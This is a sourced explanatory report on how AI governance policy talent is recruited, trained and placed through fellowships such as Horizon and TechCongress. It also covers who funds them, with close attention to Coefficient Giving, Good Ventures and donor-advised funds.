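# How AI governance talent is trained and who funds it

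## What is an AI governance talent pipeline?

AI governance is the work of deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence and making sure they comply. Governments do it through laws, export controls, purchasing rules and safety tests. Companies, universities and campaign groups contribute through internal policies, research and proposed standards. People in these jobs draft bills, brief ministers and legislators, write agency rules, compare policy options at think tanks or devise ways to check what a company has done. Much of the work requires technical knowledge that officials lack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the field, says in its policy brief that policymakers often lack the information to know when to intervene or whether a given measure would work.

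An AI governance talent pipeline is the sequence of recruitment, training, placement and retention that moves people into AI governance jobs. Organisations that run the programmes use the word too. Remco Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. He told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that Horizon "builds pipelines into public service". The word can mislead a little, since no single organisation runs every stage. One person may pass through programmes at four organisations, and another may enter halfway along, after ten years as an engineer or a lawyer.

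### From student to staffer

Ruth, a hypothetical student, is finishing a computer science degree at an American university. She is recruited through a campus group that discusses technology and society, and then through a reading course on AI policy. Christina You, who wrote about people further along the same path in *Meet the Fellows*, started in a similar way. She led a student group for socially responsible technology at the University of Southern California and held a student policy fellowship, then interned at TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in the offices of members of Congress.

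Which students hear about these openings depends on where the programmes advertise. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, an academic study of how one part of the field grew, lists career advising and web forums among the ways that community spread its ideas. Horizon's calls for applicants have appeared on an effective altruism opportunities board (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*) and on Binghamton University's careers site (*Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026).

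Ruth trains through a research fellowship, spending about three months at an institute on a paid, supervised project. She might write a paper on how customs officers could trace advanced chips. By the end she has a published piece, a mentor who will vouch for her and some idea of how officials read such papers. Not everyone needs this step, since Horizon accepts coursework, work experience or serious self-study as proof that an applicant knows a technology, and does not ask for earlier policy experience.

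Ruth's next step is a placement fellowship, in which she works in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank while an outside body pays her salary. At Horizon, she would enter at the lowest of three levels, for people who typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD. Horizon's government placements last up to two years. Fellows do much the same work as ordinary staff. Lars Erik Schönander, a TechCongress fellow whose routine Christina You recorded, spent part of each day researching what a bill should contain, sometimes starting with a stack of reports from the Congressional Research Service.

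Retention is the last stage, when the fellowship ends and Ruth takes a permanent job in the same field. TechCongress reported in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) that 35 of its 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff. One of them, Connor Sandagata, joined Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming as a policy adviser covering areas including AI, innovation and export controls. Some programmes count only people who remain on government payrolls as retained, and others include those at think tanks, so two retention rates are seldom comparable. Ruth may also go to an AI company, where the pay is better.

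### The shortage of specialists

People were complaining about governments' lack of AI expertise before the current wave of AI. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called expertise the most important thing for governments to improve, and blamed the lack of it on complicated hiring rules and on other jobs that paid better and were easier to get. *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government* (2018) judged that the federal pay scale was unlikely to change soon, and advised agencies to train their existing staff.

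Advocates most often quote the statistic that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, relies on it in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its case for giving to Horizon. Ho and O'Connell (2024), two Stanford professors, used it in the Washington Post to doubt that a federal hiring drive for AI talent would achieve much. The number comes from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *2023 State of AI in 14 Charts* (2023) put the share at 0.7% and described it as roughly flat over five years. In Stanford HAI's *AI Ethics and Public Service*, an article about the institute's own student fellowship, a manager there cited the figure as evidence that such programmes are necessary.

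The claim is now out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share was lowest in 2021, at 0.7%, and had risen to 1.96% by 2024. About 63% of 2024 graduates went to industry and 32% to academia. Subtracting the industry and academic counts in the institute's chart from its totals leaves only two people for government in 2021 and nine in 2024, across the United States and Canada combined, so a few hires can double or halve the rate.

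The underlying data come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association (CRA) sends to university departments each year. Its newest results cover all computing doctorates, not only those in AI. Departments could report employment for 1,515 people who earned American doctorates in 2025. Of these, 44 (2.9%) went to government and 61.7% went to industry. Departments had no information on another 578.

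Even an up-to-date version of the figure would be a rough guide to the need for pipelines. It covers only people with doctorates, while Horizon recruits lawyers, doctors and historians as well as engineers. The figure also does not distinguish policy advisers from scientists in government laboratories. A country could employ many AI PhDs in government and still have nobody in a senator's office who could read a technical report.

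There is better evidence on why specialists stay away from government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed recent AI PhDs from leading American universities in 2019 and received 254 complete answers. CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent* reports that government was among the least popular careers respondents had in mind when they began their doctorates. Zwetsloot, who worked on the survey before founding Horizon, told Federal News Network that only 19% had ever talked to anyone about a government job. That suggests a cause unrelated to money, which a recruiter could fix cheaply. The finding comes from a researcher who went on to run a recruitment programme with the same main donor as CSET, but the survey itself is straightforward.

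Pay still matters. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Congress could not match the salaries and shares that Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and their rivals offer. Kumar Garg, who now advises science donors, told Schneider that he took home roughly $40,000 as a White House fellow, and that even his later government salary did not compare with a friend's pay in finance. Britain has addressed the problem at its AI Security Institute by exempting it from the usual civil service pay limits.

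In Congress, the range of issues staff must cover is as much a problem as pay. LegBranch's *Congressional Brain Drain*, citing a 2020 study by the think tank New America, reported that the average legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas every day and that staff stay on Capitol Hill for an average of 3.1 years. Offices have relied on temporary help, with more than 5,750 interns working in House members' offices in 2025, according to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. Interns and other temporary staff made up about 19% of the workforce there, almost as much as the legislative staff at 21%. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that aides arrive with little direction beyond their boss wanting to do something on AI.

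Congressional staff have reported varying levels of satisfaction with their access to expertise. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites, 81% of senior congressional aides called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24% were very satisfied with their access. The Fulcrum's *Congressional staff survey* puts the share who were very satisfied at 12% in 2022 and 32% in 2023. Satisfaction therefore rose in the year chatbots brought AI to the top of the agenda, which is evidence against a steadily widening gap. However, the questions concern expertise in general, so aides may be satisfied with the advice they get on tax but not on machine learning.

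The executive branch has since lost specialists. An analysis by the journal Science, quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*, found that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health left federal jobs in 2025, equal to 14% of all such staff at the end of 2024. It is unclear how many of them knew anything about AI.

### Kinds of programme and funder

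Introductory courses and campus groups reach the most people and require the least commitment. Research fellowships pay for a few months of supervised study. Placement fellowships, such as those of Horizon and TechCongress, put outsiders in a host office, with someone other than the host paying. Other programs train people who already work in government, such as the Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. Still others work through the government's own hiring rules. *People are Policy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, offers scientists a short "tour of service" in a federal agency. Britain's technology ministry has fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector for a year.

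The AI governance field is smaller outside the United States and Europe. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) urges governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America to set up fellowships and university centres. It cites two existing organisations, the Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024, and AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants.

Foundations fund the pipeline through field-building grants, which are meant to enlarge a field's people and institutions rather than buy a particular study or policy. The best-known of these foundations is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Wealthy individuals give through their own foundations or through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose sponsor appears as the giver in tax filings, so the original donor may stay unnamed. Technology companies support some fellowships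 and hold briefings for legislators. Universities run programmes for their own students, and governments pay when they hire specialists directly.

### Effective altruism

Many of the early funders came from effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to try to do the most good. It took shape about fifteen years ago. Its basic idea, as AFP described it in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), is that people who donate or volunteer should choose important causes and get the most out of each dollar or hour. Adherents compare causes by how much harm is at stake, how much an extra person or dollar would change, and how many people already work on the problem. In the 2010s, some of them concluded that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that hardly anyone was working to prevent one. On that reasoning, they could do good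 by paying to bring capable people into the field or by making a career in it themselves.

The effective altruism movement has no leader and no agreed list of priorities. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for years. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the movement's most famous donor, was charged with fraud. He was later convicted. Critics call the movement arrogant, alarmist or cult-like. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called groups tied to it a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that campaigns for tougher AI regulation.

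A recipient of a grant from such a donor does not necessarily share the donor's views. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites a person close to Horizon who said that Horizon's fellows disagree widely about effective altruism, and that some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

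### Three readings of the programmes

On the most favourable view, the programmes are a public good. Everyone covered by a law benefits when its drafters understand the subject, but no single citizen benefits enough to pay for a specialist, so philanthropists can usefully do so. Founders Pledge adds that technical literacy guards against both too much and too little regulation. In this account, the alternative to a fellow is often a lobbyist. By Transformer's figures, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Congress relies on company briefings where it has no advice of its own. The argument is weakest in its evidence that fellows improve matters. Founders Pledge based its judgement largely on interviews with fellows and people in the policy world around them, who could speak more easily to careers and placements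 than to the quality of laws.

Others see the pipeline as a channel for donors' views. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, likened this to the network that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt built, and spoke of "planting various people in various places". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that concern about distant catastrophe would draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy.

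Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and leaves fellows' work to their host offices. It has placed fellows with both parties, nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by the Washington Examiner's count in late 2025. This answers the charge that donors give orders. It is a weaker answer to the concern that donors may influence what offices attend to without giving orders, because they choose which subjects to fund and people in their circle hear first about openings. Whether that happens depends on what the same offices would have done without the fellows, which is hard to observe. The Examiner found Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls for chips, a policy that many effective altruists favour. National security hawks favour it too, and their offices may have wanted it anyway.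 The same question arises for the Foundation for American Innovation's conservative fellows and for any fellowship that a company supports.

Another complaint is that the government should pay for this work itself. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that private fellowships are broadly positive, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay, but wondered why Congress relies on fellows when it could hire its own experts. Congress once had its own technology office but abolished it in the 1990s. According to a report quoted by Harvard's Belfer Center, Congress has not given itself the resources to absorb complex technical information and should recruit more scientists and technologists for members' offices.

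Kosar's reading does not depend on the donors' motives, and people who run the programmes can share it. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices would ideally have permanent specialists on staff, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. The disagreement is over whether the fellowships help bring this about. Offices may learn from them how useful a specialist is, and so want permanent posts. But the fellowships may also spare Congress the expense of creating those posts. Kosar points out that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

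## Who pays for the programmes?

Private donors pay for most of the best-known programmes. Coefficient Giving has the widest reach, funding student scholarships, research fellowships and placements in Congress. Several smaller donors share its concern about catastrophic risk. Foundations with a background in civil rights and public-interest technology also fund AI work, as do AI companies, but much of their money goes to advocacy, research or helping nonprofits use AI.

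### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Dustin Moskovitz made a fortune co-founding Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, has led the couple's giving since 2011. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they have given away more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health, and hold about $10 billion more in their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that the couple chose not to hire staff for the foundation. Instead, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to set up a separate research project, which grew into Coefficient Giving.

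Coefficient Giving's staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually pays. The same grant can therefore appear under Coefficient Giving's name in its own database and under Good Ventures' name in tax records. Other donors can use the recommendations too. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. This outside money had more than doubled from the year before, but Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied roughly four-fifths of the total.

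The billion covers malaria and farm animals as well as AI, and a large part of the AI money goes to technical research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a research mentorship programme, puts the technical safety team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's spending on training people for governance is harder to total, because it files such grants under several headings and often combines them with other things. Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, a copy of a Coefficient Giving grant record, lists £1,876,458 (about $2.3 million) in 2025 for two research fellowships on AI risk and a conference on technical AI governance. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach meant to build both AI safety research and AI governance. Earlier grants were smaller, and Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training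 Related to AI Policy Careers* shows that Coefficient Giving was supporting scholarships for future policy workers by 2020.

### How a grant is made

Suppose the institute where Ruth, the hypothetical student, wrote her paper on tracing chips wants money for next summer's research fellows. Until recently it could have answered Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, an open call that closed on 25 January 2026. The call covered six subjects:

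- technical tools for governance, including ways to track computing power
- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis of how advanced AI might develop and go wrong

Training programmes were eligible alongside research projects, and so were general grants to established organisations.

The institute would first send Coefficient Giving a short expression of interest, which the funder suggested should take no more than an hour. Most applicants would hear back within a week. If the reply was encouraging, the institute would spend two to six hours writing a full proposal, and staff would aim to decide within three weeks whether to investigate. A staff member would then question the applicants, help them revise the plan and settle a budget. If Coefficient Giving recommended the grant, the money might come from Good Ventures or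 from one of more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such opportunities. Applicants could choose whether those donors saw their application materials.

Coefficient Giving's first grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years. It would consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, once it had more evidence of success, and it sometimes topped up a grant before the money ran out. A new programme therefore has to show results fairly soon or find another funder.

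Coefficient Giving's staff looked first at the applicant's track record, judgement and theory of change (how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe), and then at the project's cost and risks. Ruth's institute would have a good chance, since tracing chips bears directly on who can build the most powerful systems. An equally good fellowship on bias in hiring software would probably have needed another funder, because the call excluded governance work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving invited proposals from across the political spectrum and expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but told them that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their odds.

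A second call has looser terms. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, describes Coefficient Giving's programme for capacity-building, meaning work that prepares society to deal with the risks of very advanced AI. Individuals and organisations can apply for money for fellowships, courses, retreats, regular discussion groups, podcasts or career advice. Grants average around $300,000, and most decisions take under three months. Projects must still concern the risks of "transformative" AI, defined as AI that would change civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they can also contribute to debate about its benefits.

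Coefficient Giving has begun to rely less on open calls for governance. When it closed its governance call, it said it wanted more of its staff to look for gaps and fill them. Its later scheme, *Project Tailwind*, seeks founders for new AI safety initiatives. On the technical side, according to the MATS notice, junior grantmakers interview experts, assess possible projects and pitch neglected work to people who might take it on. A funder that works this way can get useful projects started that nobody had thought to propose, but it also has more control over what the field does, since the idea for a programme may come from the funder itself.

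### Other donors worried about catastrophic risk

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor in this group. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names him and Moskovitz as funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several advisers to recommend grants. He also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. Moskovitz and Tuna gave the institute $1 million about a decade ago, according to Forbes India.

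Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge advise wealthy people on where to give. Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs who have promised part of their proceeds to charity. It recommended Horizon to them, arguing that Horizon could grow a great deal and that new gifts would therefore add to its work "without necessarily displacing other funders". Gifts made on this advice are hard to trace in public records because members may pay from a personal account or through an intermediary. Founders Pledge itself is not among the organisations that list grants to Horizon.

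People who work at AI companies may soon become more important funders. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in the company's shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of safety funding to AI companies' stock market listings. Moskovitz and Tuna also hold a stake in Anthropic, through a nonprofit vehicle.

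### Foundations and public-interest technology

Other funders, including the Ford Foundation, came to AI from concerns about civil rights, democracy and work. In 2019, Ford worked with the Hewlett Foundation and the think tank New America to help launch the Public Interest Technology University Network, which supports courses and projects at member universities for students who want to use technical skills in public service. The network is also a talent pipeline, though it covers more than AI and does not start from concerns about catastrophic risk.

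Ford is also one of ten foundations behind Humanity AI, a pooled fund that also includes MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 to organisations such as TechEquity, which campaigns on the technology industry's economic effects, and $3 million for AI Civics, a project to involve communities in decisions about AI through public libraries. *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the recipients also include the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Council on Foreign Relations, and that the fund has set aside $10 million for an open call.

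None of the recipients Almeida names exists mainly to train or place policy staff. The grants may still create jobs for former fellows, since the recipients employ researchers and advocates. But a student interested in workers' rights and AI will find fewer specialised routes into a congressional office than one interested in AI catastrophes.

The Hewlett Foundation gives to both sides of that division. In April 2026 it described $10 million in exploratory grants on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The largest went to centres at Stanford's Hoover Institution and at Vanderbilt University. Others went to AI Now, which is critical of the AI industry, and to RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and Georgetown University, all of which have housed fellows or specialists from the catastrophic-risk side. A host office may thus get its general funding from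 one foundation while another pays the fellow.

### AI companies

AI companies have spent more visibly on research and on getting people to use their products than on policy training. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, whose projects include monitors for deceptive AI agents and tools for detecting biological threats. These grants don't directly train policy staff, though researchers who work on the projects may later advise governments.

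The largest company fellowship is Anthropic's. Associated Press' *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026) reports that the company will spend $150 million to hire 1,000 fellows and place them for a year with nonprofits, where they will help staff use AI. At least 400 host organisations will also get $10,000 each and free credits for Claude, the company's chatbot. The $150 million is nearly 30 times what Horizon spent in 2024.

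Claude Corps resembles a placement fellowship, since an outside body pays people to work for a host, but the hosts are charities and the work concerns the funder's own product. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Associated Press that she hoped others would build on the idea. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, objected that companies cannot define their own altruistic duties and that the public must. Her complaint applies to corporate giving in general. Some companies have also paid for fellows in congressional offices, where the interests at stake are more direct.

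### Horizon's donors

Horizon's publications and its donors' filings give a fairly detailed picture of its budget. Its programme began inside its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advertised a technology policy fellowship with placements of six or twelve months to start in 2022. According to its grant record, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including payments to some host organisations and the costs of running the programme. Five fellows went to government offices and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits, including one to CSET, whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy.

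The idea came from Remco Zwetsloot, who had struggled to bring technical people into policy while recruiting for CSET and ran the project before Horizon became a separate organisation. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning and that the plan was always for it to become one funder among several after the launch grants. The article names two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. FundsforNGOs, a directory of donors, reports that Horizon takes no government or corporate money.

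An American charity such as Horizon must file an annual return, Form 990, but does not have to make its donors' names public. Foundations and other charities must list the grants they make, so their grants to Horizon can be found by searching their returns. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by Grantable, a company that helps charities find grants, gathers these entries and lists 11 payers and $30.1 million for 2022 to 2024.

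| Payer | Type | Amount | Share | Purpose the payer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation | $11.84m | 39% | General support |
| National Philanthropic Trust | Sponsor of donor-advised funds | $7.53m | 25% | Health |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Community foundation and sponsor of donor-advised funds | $6.45m | 21% | Education |
| Vanguard Charitable | Sponsor of donor-advised funds | $3.40m | 11% | Recipient's exempt purpose |
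| Seven others | Mixed | $0.86m | 3% | Various |

Good Ventures, National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation account for about 86% of the total, or 97% with Vanguard Charitable. The other payers include the Packard Foundation, which gave $75,000, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and passed on about $105,000.

Horizon's tax returns confirm the biggest entry. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax data, shows 2022 revenue of $11,937,990, exactly the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate. Grantable lists the Good Ventures grant under 2023, probably because Horizon recorded it when it was promised and Good Ventures recorded it when it was paid.

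When a charity tests how broad its support is, it may count a private donor's gifts only up to 2% of its total. Horizon's 2022 return reports $11,599,230 above that limit, which is exactly the Good Ventures grant minus the 2%. The public copy omits the donor's name, but a single donor must have supplied more than 99% of Horizon's income that year.

The other figures fit less well. Grantable dates the $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to 2022, but Horizon's income that year was too low to account for it. So were its total gifts in 2023, which Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, puts at $3.93 million. Horizon may have received the money in instalments, or the entry may be wrong. Across the three years, Horizon reported revenue of $29.4 million, including investment income, about $0.7 million less than the payers' total for grants alone. The table is therefore a good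 guide to who the large payers were, but the percentages could shift by a few points.

### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund lets a donor give money or shares to a sponsor, such as National Philanthropic Trust, and take the tax deduction at once. The sponsor then legally owns the money. Later, sometimes years later, the donor advises the sponsor to send some of it to a particular charity, and the sponsor nearly always agrees. The sponsor's tax return doesn't show which account a grant came from.

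People use these funds for ordinary reasons, including convenience and avoiding begging letters. The charity often knows who the donor is even when the public does not. The Lonsdale fund may be one such case, since the Chronicle names it as a supporter but it is not among the 11 payers. The stated purposes are little help. For example, National Philanthropic Trust said its $7.5 million was for health, which fits Horizon's biosecurity work but hardly the rest.

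About 59% of the money in Grantable's list came from organisations that sponsor donor-advised funds, counting two smaller ones, Daffy and Morgan Stanley's fund. A little of this might be the sponsors' own money, because community foundations also make grants at their own discretion. But an account holder probably chose the $6.5 million grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to a new Washington nonprofit.

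This makes it impossible to say how far Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2022 almost all its income came from Good Ventures. Grantable lists no grants from Good Ventures in 2024, and about 97% of the grants it does list came from sponsors of donor-advised funds. Horizon may have found new donors, as Zwetsloot said it needed to. But Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna also keep money in donor-advised funds, so some of the new grants could be theirs, though no public document shows this. On the available figures, the couple's share of the three-year total could be anywhere from 40% to 98%. The upper figure assumes that all the money from unnamed donors was theirs.

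In between these possibilities, the unnamed donors may be different people who gave on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. More than 20 philanthropists outside Good Ventures have asked to give this way. Horizon would then have several sources of money but still depend heavily on the judgement of Coefficient Giving's staff. Measuring how concentrated the funding is would therefore require knowing who advised each grant as well as who paid it.

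Horizon could settle much of this by publishing a list of its large donors, with their permission. It had net assets of $19.9 million at the end of 2024, nearly four times that year's spending, so it could probably afford to lose a donor who objected.

### TechCongress, GovAI and the Foundation for American Innovation

Horizon also makes grants to other organisations. In 2023, according to Cause IQ, it gave $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs an older fellowship for scientists in government. Together, the grants equalled more than a fifth of Horizon's spending that year. TechCongress predates Horizon and has had other backers, but part of its 2023 income came from Horizon, which Good Ventures had largely financed. Counting the two as separate options for young technologists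 would therefore overstate the variety of their funding.

Open Philanthropy has also been among the main supporters of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford University and runs three-month research fellowships. Someone who completes both a GovAI and a Horizon fellowship is therefore likely to have been supported by the same donor both times.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which trains conservative staff, is the same kind of charity as Horizon under American tax law. Unless it chooses to name its donors, outsiders have to piece together a list from other organisations' tax returns, with the same gaps wherever the money came through a donor-advised fund. Critics who object to unnamed donors funding Horizon's fellows have the same reason to ask who funds the foundation's fellows.

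## How does a fellowship turn an outsider into a policy worker?

Remco Zwetsloot designed Horizon's fellowship to address a hiring problem he had faced at CSET. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring technical people with no policy experience was "really risky", and that it was often easier to hire someone from the policy world and teach them the basics of AI. A placement fellowship moves most of that risk to a sponsor, the outside organisation that runs the programme and pays the fellow. The sponsor chooses and trains the newcomer, and the host office sees months of their work before deciding whether to offer them a job.

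### Selection

Ruth, the hypothetical student, would have to apply most of a year before her first day at work. Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon expected to make most of its offers by the end of November. Training runs from January to March 2027, matching takes place in April and May, and placements typically start in the summer.

Applicants to Horizon answer written questions, do interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. The tasks resemble those in a real placement, and Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, a summary of the 2026 terms, calls the process a "fit test" for people who are unsure whether policy work would suit them. Horizon values attitude, ability and knowledge over formal credentials. This helps people without the usual degrees, but it gives Horizon's staff considerable discretion, since attitude is harder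 to score than a list of publications.

A Horizon fellow's experience determines where they can work. Junior fellows like Ruth can work only at think tanks, so she could not go straight to a Senate committee, even with her knowledge of chip tracing. People with a PhD or at least three years of relevant work can apply to the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. For 2027, Horizon added a senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience and a record of leadership. Senior fellows might run a project or advise senior officials.

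Some applicants to the Horizon Fellowship have already met Horizon's staff at a workshop. In 2026 Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation advertised a joint one in Washington for people considering a move into AI policy. Harvard University's careers notice *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists panels, small-group discussions and time with hiring managers. The initial application takes about 15 minutes. Many past participants have gone on to the Horizon Fellowship or the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, so for some the workshop serves as an early round of recruitment.

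Horizon's cohorts are small but have grown from 15 fellows at the start to 35 for 2026. It wrote in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), that the main limit on further growth was the number of its staff.

### Training

Horizon's training is part-time and mostly online, so that fellows can keep their jobs until the placement begins. Zwetsloot described it in 2023 as roughly ten weeks on how the policy world works, who the main players are and how to write for policymakers, with guest speakers who had worked in policy for some time. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of people who work on emerging technology.

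An engineer may have to learn to put the recommendation at the top of a two-page memo, for a reader who has ten minutes and no interest in the method. She also needs to know whether an agency can act under existing law or must wait for Congress, because that determines who should receive her proposal. Ten weeks of part-time training can cover only the basics of this, and fellows learn the rest in their host offices.

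The 2026 training also covered current policy debates on AI and biosecurity. A sponsor's priorities could influence these sessions more easily than a lesson on memo writing, if only through the choice of readings and speakers. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon does not impart policy positions to fellows, but the public descriptions of the course are too brief to check this.

### Matching

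Each Horizon fellow decides which offices to approach. Horizon's staff suggest matches, make introductions, comment on applications, help with interview practice and deal with the offices' hiring managers. The offices interview the fellows and make offers. Most fellows receive more than one offer, according to Binghamton University's notice for the 2027 cohort. Past hosts include the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, which has also trained conservative staff of its own.

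Horizon reports that it matches nearly 100% of its fellows with a host office. This is limited evidence of demand, because the host does not pay the fellow's salary and Horizon has already rejected applicants it thought unsuitable. The rate does not show how many offices would create a post for the same person out of their own budgets.

### Daily work

Once a placement starts, the host office supervises the fellow and sets the work. Zwetsloot said that fellows' work in the first cohorts included auditing AI tools for equity, studying technology infrastructure in Africa and following biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free home tests and masks during the Covid pandemic. Horizon's staff occasionally contact fellows to offer career advice. A regular fellow's term lasts 12 months and a junior fellow's six, with the possibility of a second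 term. Zwetsloot said that fellows could use a second year to move from a think tank into government or the other way.

Victoria Houed, who applied to the TechCongress fellowship in 2019, told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*) that she arrived knowing only what she had seen in the news and thinking that the loudest people on social media held the power. She found that influence depended more on leadership posts, committee seats and seniority than on good ideas. Lars Erik Schönander, another TechCongress fellow, had already briefed congressional staff on technology while working for the Foundation for American Innovation, but said it "felt odd" to recommend policies without having worked in Congress. During his fellowship he helped the Senate Small Business Committee draft proposals for renewing a multibillion-dollar programme that funds research by small companies.

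### Pay

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon tried to pay enough that money would not be the reason people refused, but not so much that it would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The annual rates have risen since.

| Horizon programme | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow | Health care or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, late 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | Not offered | Additional stipend |
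| Fellowship, 2026 cohort | $75,000 | $113,000 | Not offered | $15,000 |
| Fellowship, 2027 cohort | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 | Not offered | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | From $250,000 | Additional stipend |

Fellows in the 2026 and 2027 cohorts also get $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards moving to Washington. A regular fellow therefore cost Horizon $131,000 for a full year in 2026, before relocation and staff time. Ruth would receive much less than the table suggests, because a single six-month term at the 2027 junior rate pays $39,000.

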